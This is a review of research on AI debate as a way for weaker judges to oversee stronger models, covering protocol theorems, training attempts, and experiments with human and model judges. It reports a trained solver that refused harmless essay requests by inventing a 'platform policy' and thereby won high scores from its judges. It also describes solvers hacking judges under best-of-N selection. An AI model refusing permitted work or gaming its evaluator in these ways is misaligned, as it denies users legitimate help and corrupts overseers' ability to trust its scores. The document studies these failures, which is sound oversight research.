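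Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long task, so the theorem assumes a limit, K, on how strongly the final answer depends on the individual judgements. If no prediction is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K². It is called "constant" because it doesn't depend on the length of the task, but the published protocol requires millions of judgements even when K is 1. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a handful of judgements will be enough.

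The bigger limitation is that Alice has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this may be infeasible because a trained model may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. If the model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps.

The obfuscated argument problem can return if Alice saves work by writing only her own 1,000 steps and then expanding only the one Bob picks. This takes 2,000 steps in total, but if neither player can tell which of the first 1,000 is wrong, Bob can't choose well without expanding all of them.

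The post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on by giving her a similar problem in which he has secretly planted a solution. In the factoring example, he might multiply two large primes and ask her to recover them. If she couldn't, her assurance that another number has no factors in some range would be very weak evidence. This test works for only some kinds of problem.

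### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Alice expand only part of her argument but gives Bob an easier job. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one, and Alice wins points by showing that his estimates are wrong. If one of 1,000 subclaims is false and neither player knows which, Bob can give each a 99.9% chance of being true, and Alice can't do any better.

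Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question by calling the main claim true or false.
2. Bob gives the probability that the claim is true. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and Alice earns a small payoff if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
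4. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of answers to the subclaims. The computer draws one combination and works out whether the claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 3 and 4 for it. At the lowest level, a human judge rules on the chosen subclaim instead, and Alice gains or loses according to whether she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

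Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Take the claim that a tax program works. Alice splits it into two subclaims, that the program reads the forms correctly and that it calculates the tax correctly. Both must be true for the program to work. The judge can check either one. In this small debate, the protocol multiplies Alice's payoffs by 1/4 for her answer, 1/2 for the comparison between Bob's estimates, and 1 for the judge's ruling. The table gives her average payoffs.

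| Situation | Her answer | Comparison of Bob's estimates | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program works. Alice says so, and Bob is honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The program works. Bob gives it 20%, then admits that both parts work | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| The program works. Bob gives it 20%, then gives each part 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| One part is broken, and nobody knows which. Alice says the program works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
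| One part is broken, and nobody knows which. Alice says the program fails | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Bob is penalized for lying about a working program whether or not his estimates are consistent. If he gives the program a 20% chance of working and then admits that both parts work, his estimates contradict each other. Alice predicted that 20% was too low, so she earns ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40. Bob can keep his estimates consistent by giving a 40% chance that only the reading works, a 40% chance that only the calculation works, and a 20% chance that both do. Each part then has a 60% chance of working. Alice picks either part and says 60% is too low, the judge finds that the part works, and she earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. In both cases Bob loses 0.45, compared with 0.25 if he had been honest. The stakes rise each round so that he can't profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

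Now suppose the program gives a wrong total on a test form, so both players know one of the parts is broken. Bob gives the program no chance of working and each part a 50% chance. If Alice has said the program works, she earns nothing for her answer. She can pick a part and bet that 50% is too high or too low, but she is as likely to lose 0.50 as to gain it. She would have earned 0.25 by admitting the program fails, so Bob has made lying unprofitable even though he hasn't found the fault.

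Alice's payoff for her answer depends only on whether it agrees with Bob's estimate. If Bob mistakenly gave the broken program an 80% chance of working, Alice would earn 0.20 for saying that it works and 0.05 for saying that it fails. The later payoffs penalize Bob for such mistakes, but Alice has an incentive to be honest only if he learns to avoid them. So Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. In the theorem, he can consult copies of Alice's strategy and use somewhat more computing power than she has.

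### Stability

The protocol can reward honest arguments only if they are *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Alice's argument from 1,000 subclaims is very unstable. Each subclaim could have only a 0.1% chance of being wrong even though the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,000. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose Alice identifies 66 of 99 papers as supporting a treatment and concludes that most of them do. She would have to be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, for the conclusion to be false, so ρ is about 4.

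Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is *completeness*: if Alice can find a stable argument and correctly answer every subclaim that might come up in it, she can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate can go down a level. In the tax example, ρ is 2 and d is 1, which gives the 0.25 in the table. The second is *soundness*, which doesn't require stability: for any strategy Alice uses that often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below 1/ρ^(d+1).

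Together, the results imply that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where she commits first to the strategy that is best for her if Bob responds as well as he can. Developers could imitate this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the error and corrected the theorem in the July 2026 revision.

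These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so Alice may still succeed with a false answer to a particular one. The proof also keeps the number of subclaims per split small, because the computing power it allows Bob grows exponentially with that number. The relevant factor is 64 with two subclaims and over a billion with ten, so splitting 99 papers all at once would be infeasible.

Alice could avoid that problem by arranging 1,024 subclaims in ten levels of two, but this wouldn't make her argument more stable. Each split has a ρ of 2, so her guaranteed payoff for honesty falls to 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005. A developer would find it very hard to train on such a small difference.

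The protocol therefore doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. It gives Alice no reliable reward for either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable for their protocol and think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right. That seems reasonable for scientific evidence, but a valid mathematical proof also depends on every step being right. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts in Lean and using debate for the rest. It is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments that a model could find.

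### Sensitive debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler procedure. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, such as majority vote. Bob first works out ρ, the conclusion's sensitivity to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion. The players repeat this until they reach a subclaim that the judge can decide.

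Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of the 99 papers support the treatment, and says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding one by picking at random. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 do, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

In general, if a claim is false, each random choice among its subclaims has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false one. Over d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim. If each of the 99 subclaims splits into 99 more, and each of those into 99, there are 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 290 debates have a 99% chance.

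The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for every individual question and because honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each player does best by being honest whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to reach in training, but report no training experiments.

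Much as before, Alice must know the answers to her subclaims and be able to find a stable argument. The players also need a rule that everyone accepts for combining subclaims, but in many real disputes people disagree about how much each piece of evidence should count.

The theorem also assumes the judge's final ruling is correct. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 290 debates. A developer would then have to compare Alice's loss rates on different questions, because a single loss wouldn't prove her answer false.

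The new protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues prove that this limit is hard to overcome. They treat human judgement as a black box, so a protocol can use people's judgements but not any knowledge of how people arrive at them. Under that assumption, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ judgements to find a flaw reliably. For Alice's 1,000 subclaims, this means checking something like 1,000 of them. A better protocol would have to use further structure in human judgement, and nobody has shown what that structure might be.

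Bob only checks sensitivity and picks at random, so the judge may not need a second powerful model. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give protocols in which one untrusted model convinces a weak verifier. They argue that debate relies on doubtful assumptions, such as two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their main protocols need a condition close to stability, in which the answer stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. The verifier can then check only a sample. When one wrong judgement could change the answer, the verifier may have to check them all, so fragile arguments remain a problem even without a second debater.

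### An attempt to train the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover had to break down a claim such as "this is the correct answer to the question" into subclaims, and the estimator had to give probabilities for them. Both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters.

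GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge and ruled on the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per claim in each round. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to reduce its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the verdicts. They updated the prover with GRPO every five rounds, about 20 times in all.

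Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its behaviour stayed very close to the original model's, so the rewards had hardly changed it. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

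Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled into *degenerate strategies*, which exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The training curves show little evidence of exploitation. A prover that had found an exploit should have moved away from its starting behaviour and earned more reward, but this one did neither. The results look more like a failure to learn than convergence on a bad strategy.

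This is weak evidence against the theory. The completeness theorem assumes that Alice can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it, but these provers often couldn't write a relevant subclaim. The theory also assumes that the final rulings are correct, but Guan and Hou found that the rewards were only weakly related to correctness. Errors by the language model judges may have contributed to this. The estimator also learned directly from the judges' verdicts instead of the original protocol's payoffs, so the experiment tested a somewhat different game.

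Guan and Hou acknowledge that they haven't refuted prover-estimator debate, but they argue that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between its incentives and the way models learn, not just from a lack of scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the rewards were noisy. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so they couldn't test whether the protocol prevents it.

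Their broader concern is still a good one, because a proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that training will reach it. This gap is especially wide in prover-estimator debate. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with an algorithm that needs the true answers at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run it in practice, so developers would have to find a good strategy for Bob by ordinary training. Sensitive debate may be easier in this respect because it gives Bob explicit instructions, so Alice is the main player who has to learn.

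Guan and Hou propose starting with simpler parts of the problem. A developer would first make sure that the judge's rulings were reliable and that the prover could write sensible subclaims. The developer would then train the estimator on those subclaims until its probabilities were accurate, and only then train the two models against each other. Once that worked, researchers could plant hidden flaws and test whether the protocol discouraged obfuscated arguments.

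## When reading a debate makes a judge more accurate

In most debate experiments that don't train the models, researchers prompt existing models to argue about questions with known answers. They then show the transcript to a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and count how often the judge is right.

### The first experiments and the hidden passage

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard questions about passages from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used. People who read short arguments for the competing answers, in one turn or two, were no more accurate than people who didn't.

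In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, only the debaters could read the passage. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single debater argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same with language models as debaters, and also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently more accurate than the judge answering alone. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

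When the judge can't see the passage, debaters can help simply by revealing what it says. Suppose the question is why a character in a story left town, and the judge hasn't read the story. A debater who quotes the line where she gives her reason has practically settled the question, without the judge having to check any reasoning. By contrast, a judge looking at a faulty program can already see all the code but can't tell which line is wrong.

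Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrank when researchers let the judge read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from debaters finding evidence. That help is useful when there is too much for the judge to read, such as a million lines of logs, because a debater can point to the right line. But an advantage gained this way is weak evidence that debate helps with arguments the judge can read in full but can't follow.

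### What debate has to beat

In the usual form of consultancy, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time, however capable the consultant is. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies between people arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

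This makes consultancy rather easy to beat, since a real model usually argues for the answer it thinks is right. In *open consultancy*, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant chooses its own answer. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time, so debate is better than simply trusting the model only if it makes the judge more accurate than that.

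In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people this harder test. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that answered three of the four correctly, and they knew it was usually right. Half first read model-written arguments for both answers.

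People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, so neither group beat the model's 75%. The researchers had predicted a larger improvement from the arguments and found no significant effect. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong. People who had seen both sides moved less towards the model's answer, which helps when the model is wrong and can hurt when it is right.

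### One critique on code, puzzles and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy on tasks where the judge can see everything. A solver writes an answer, and a second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer judges the answer. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests as ground truth, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

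They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which, like the Matthews correlation coefficient, penalises a judge for accepting everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's picks for that class that were correct with the share of answers in that class that the judge found. A judge who accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would have an accuracy of 60.8% on the puzzles but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

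*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairs on olympiad-style mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in every format.

| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Answer only | Answer and solver's defence (consultancy) | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
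| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
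| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In three of the five original pairs, judges were 14 to 16 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though simpler instructions to the judge cut the gain on code to 7 points. The other two pairs showed no gain, but the experiment was too small to detect one below about 3 to 5 points.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair on code, false acceptances fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%, while false rejections stayed near 3.5%. One problem in this set is to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the solver's program ruled out only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted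 the program. When the critic objected that the lower limit was wrong, the judge worked out the limit itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. For the pairs that gained accuracy, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it read them. With the larger Qwen pair, one critique costs about 2 cents per programming problem, compared with 6 cents for the full debate. More text or computation alone does not explain the gain. On code, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant gave no significant improvement with the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

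Debate helped less on mathematics than the comparison with consultancy suggests. The gpt-oss judge scored 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well when it saw only the answer. The solver's defence had made the judge less accurate, and the critic reversed that effect. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with a critic than with the answer alone.

### The gap between critic and judge

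Elasky and colleagues attribute the split among the original pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claim instead of repeating it.

For the first condition, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who sees only the answer. In the two pairs that gained nothing, critic and judge scored about the same. In all five pairs, including the two where it didn't help as a critic, the stronger model was better at classifying answers than at producing them, so it wasn't enough for checking to be easier than solving.

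To test the second condition, they had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. The judges in the three successful pairs did so in nearly all their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. In one case, the solver's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named that input. The judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

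Five pairs are too few to establish the explanation. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so this experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The labels for checking also came from a single model, and no person tested how reliable they were.

Even the better judges may not check very much. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to err on harder problems. But the researchers suspect that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's.

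If that is right, a developer could drop the judge and get nearly the same labels by asking the critic for a verdict, as long as the critic is honest. Here the critic had little incentive to be dishonest, because it was allowed to agree with the solver and had not been trained to win.

Improving the judge had a similar effect to adding a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code with the 122-billion-parameter model that was already serving as solver and critic, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With simpler instructions as well, it fell to 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant. The gap shrank because the judge scored higher without a critic, while scores after debate barely changed.

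A commenter on the June post who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, and consultancy pushes judges towards accepting everything. The researchers replied that plain accuracy rose too, by about 11 points for each pair on the puzzles and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. The second objection was that a critic who is allowed to agree isn't an adversary, so the experiment tested a "scaffolded grader" rather than debate. The researchers accepted this description of the format and said they wanted to train models in both kinds of game.

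### Two experts who disagree

In a true debate, each side has to defend its position. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this format in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level question and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, got only 19.6% of the questions right on their own.

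After a five-turn debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. They were right 57.0% of the time when each expert made its case without replying to the other, so the exchange itself seems to have confused them. Debate did somewhat better with stronger judges.

In the method Jiang and colleagues propose, each expert looks for the point their disagreement depends on and may then switch to the other's answer. This raised the judges' accuracy to 62.1%, but always trusting the more accurate expert in each pair would have given 64.6%. The judge also contributed very little, because the experts ended up agreeing on an answer in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted it. The method relies on the experts being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume, but debate was supposed to be useful when experts might be dishonest.

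### Choosing the best of many answers

All these experiments use the solver's answers without optimising them for the judge's approval. In training, the solver would learn to write answers the judge approves of. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a substitute for training that takes less compute, called *best-of-N sampling*. The solver writes N answers to a question, and the researchers keep the one the judge rates highest. As N grows, the selection increasingly favours whatever the judge rates highly, including answers it rates highly by mistake.

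The group used 28 programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, chosen so that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would usually fail but sometimes succeed. For each one, Sonnet wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is more than 50,000 texts per question, at a cost of about $500. A weaker open model then read answers, either alone or with a critique and rebuttal, and gave the probability that each was correct.

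Without a critic, selecting from more answers on code and Lean raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct answers, so judge hacking occurred without any training. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. When the judge also read a critique, selection raised accuracy on code and Lean too. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

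The researchers also tried making the critic stronger by selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating, but this made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy. In a follow-up comment, one of them reported that averaging the judge's ratings over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique helped little. The experiment used so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit, and a stronger critic might matter more once a solver has learned to get past an ordinary one.

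One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how crudely the judge can respond to a critique. The problem includes the case of a token that starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves at random to a neighbouring point. It takes 5 steps on average to visit both ends, but the solver's formula gave 6. One critic also miscalculated the value as 6, and the judge leaned towards accepting the formula, with a probability of 0.59. Another critic calculated 4, and the judge rejected the formula outright. Arcadia Alignment presents this second critique as a success. The judge's verdict was right, but the critic's arithmetic was wrong again.

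Best-of-N is also a limited substitute for training because it treats every question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a trained solver would learn on one question and then use on all of them. Another limit is that the judge had to answer in a single word, though letting it reason first changed little on the programming problems.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight holds up as the overseen model grows stronger. They compared debate with the deduction game Mafia, a game of finding a backdoor in code, and a wargame. They measured each side's strength by Elo ratings, as in chess, where a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. They then estimated the success rate of *nested oversight*, a chain in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success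 rate of the four games at a given gap, but the rate fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger. Debate may have come first partly because of the choice of games, since the comparison depends on how each game defines success for the overseer.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each pairing a true statement with a false one, about ten scientific and technical developments such as supersonic aircraft and black hole images. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. In the main conditions, people said which statement they believed, went through a debate or a consultancy, and then answered again. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, with 92 in the main debate condition.

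Accuracy in that condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), as 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. Consultancy changed more minds but did not improve accuracy. Among 80 people, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement after debate is encouraging, but the group was still right in only 53 of 92 cases, which is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. The group started below half partly because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half the people held a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Accuracy among those people rose from 20% to 44%, still less than half.

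Carro and colleagues' experiment hasn't established that the benefit carries over to related questions, though they suggest it does. In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers point out that this accuracy is almost the same as in the main condition, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better.

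*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study with more familiar claims, found a similar pattern. When people judged claims about COVID-19, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Both studies assigned the consultant its answer, so they don't show that debate works better than a model arguing for the answer it would choose itself.

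### Juries

If a debate has several judges, their errors might partly cancel out. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges were most accurate with weighted voting, where each vote counts in proportion to the voter's confidence. With this method, the accuracy of groups of three rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

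The researchers calculated these votes from existing answers, by putting people who had read the same debate in different conditions into 72 groups. After the debate, the results of the two voting rules differ by two groups. Some of the advantage over single judges also comes simply from combining votes. If three people judge independently and each is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right about 61% of the time.

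Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Across the main debate condition and the deliberation groups, people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, while those who gave a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. A developer could therefore discard the hesitant verdicts, but this would remove many of the verdicts. Talking the question over in groups after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

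Juries of models gave mixed results. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to follow the majority, and a copy in the minority gave way more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Discussion did help panels of seven with a mix of models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the models and personas were varied together, it is unclear which made the difference. Larger panels were no better than small ones.

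### Why people gained more than models

Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models mostly don't. But the two kinds of judge faced different tasks, even though they read the same debates. The people started at 41.3% accuracy, while most of the proprietary models started between 85% and 93%, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Debate could therefore raise those models' accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so the debaters seem to have talked it out of things it knew.

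So that some models would start out wrong, the researchers told them to hold a false belief about the topic and to give it up only for sufficiently strong reasons. Two of the five proprietary models then improved significantly, GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. Unlike a person who doesn't know the relevant fact, a model given these instructions may know the right answer and be playing a part, so if it refuses to change its verdict, it could just be following the instructions.

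That makes the experiments with people similar to the earlier ones with the hidden passage. The participants couldn't look anything up, so a debater who mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 was telling them something new. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The model judges in the experiments on code and puzzles already had all the information but needed help with the reasoning, and a critic helped them only when it was better at the task than they were.

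None of these recent experiments put people in that second position, with a long program or proof in front of them and a critic pointing at one line, so it is not known whether people would check the critic's claim more carefully than the models did. The people judging the debates about Concorde could not check the claims. The opposing debater told them that no such aircraft had ever worked reliably, and they had to decide which debater sounded more believable.

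## What happens when models are trained to win debates

A solver in training changes its answers to suit the judge. One possible defence is a judge that reasons before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether such a judge is harder to exploit in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used general instructions with no known right answer, such as requests for essays, and treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth. It rated each answer from 0 to 9.

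They trained smaller judges to reproduce these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The two kinds performed similarly on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 88, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 86.

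The difference appeared when the researchers trained solvers against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. With the judges that scored immediately, most solvers reached the maximum reward, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave their answers rose at first and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. With the reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, however, they found that the rising scores did not mean the training had succeeded.

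A Llama solver with 8 billion parameters was asked for 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. It refused, citing "platform policy". It then wrote a line suggesting that its response had ended, added a note approving of the refusal, and made up a policy that banned essays, personal development plans and text of any length. The solver used the same trick in all of the roughly 100 answers the researchers checked. They rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b, which scored the answers, several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave high scores.

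The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the creative writing part, the same solver beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, a better result than Gemini 2.5's. So approval from a second, stronger judge is poor evidence that a solver hasn't hacked the first. However, the solvers fooled gpt-oss-120b only when the training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, the solvers still hacked them, but gpt-oss-120b marked the answers down.

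### Early training on reading questions

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. They used reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset and hid the passage from the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated each question, one assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each received more reward the more confident the judge was in its answer.

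Over training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the passage, which is useful to a judge who can't read the passage. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation mattered, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a solver to find better answers.

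### One model in both roles

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The solver started as a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver began slightly below that but soon overtook it.

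Each debate had four steps:

1. The model, prompted as the solver, reasons privately and then writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, prompted as the critic, reads the visible solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The frozen judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
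4. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

Both players also lost reward for formatting errors, and the critic lost some for exceeding a word limit.

To train the critic, the researchers had the model write one solution and then several critiques of it, and reinforced the critiques that won more votes. To train the solver, they had the model write several solutions to one problem, each followed by a critique. About half of each batch trained the critic and the rest trained the solver, and both halves updated the same parameters.

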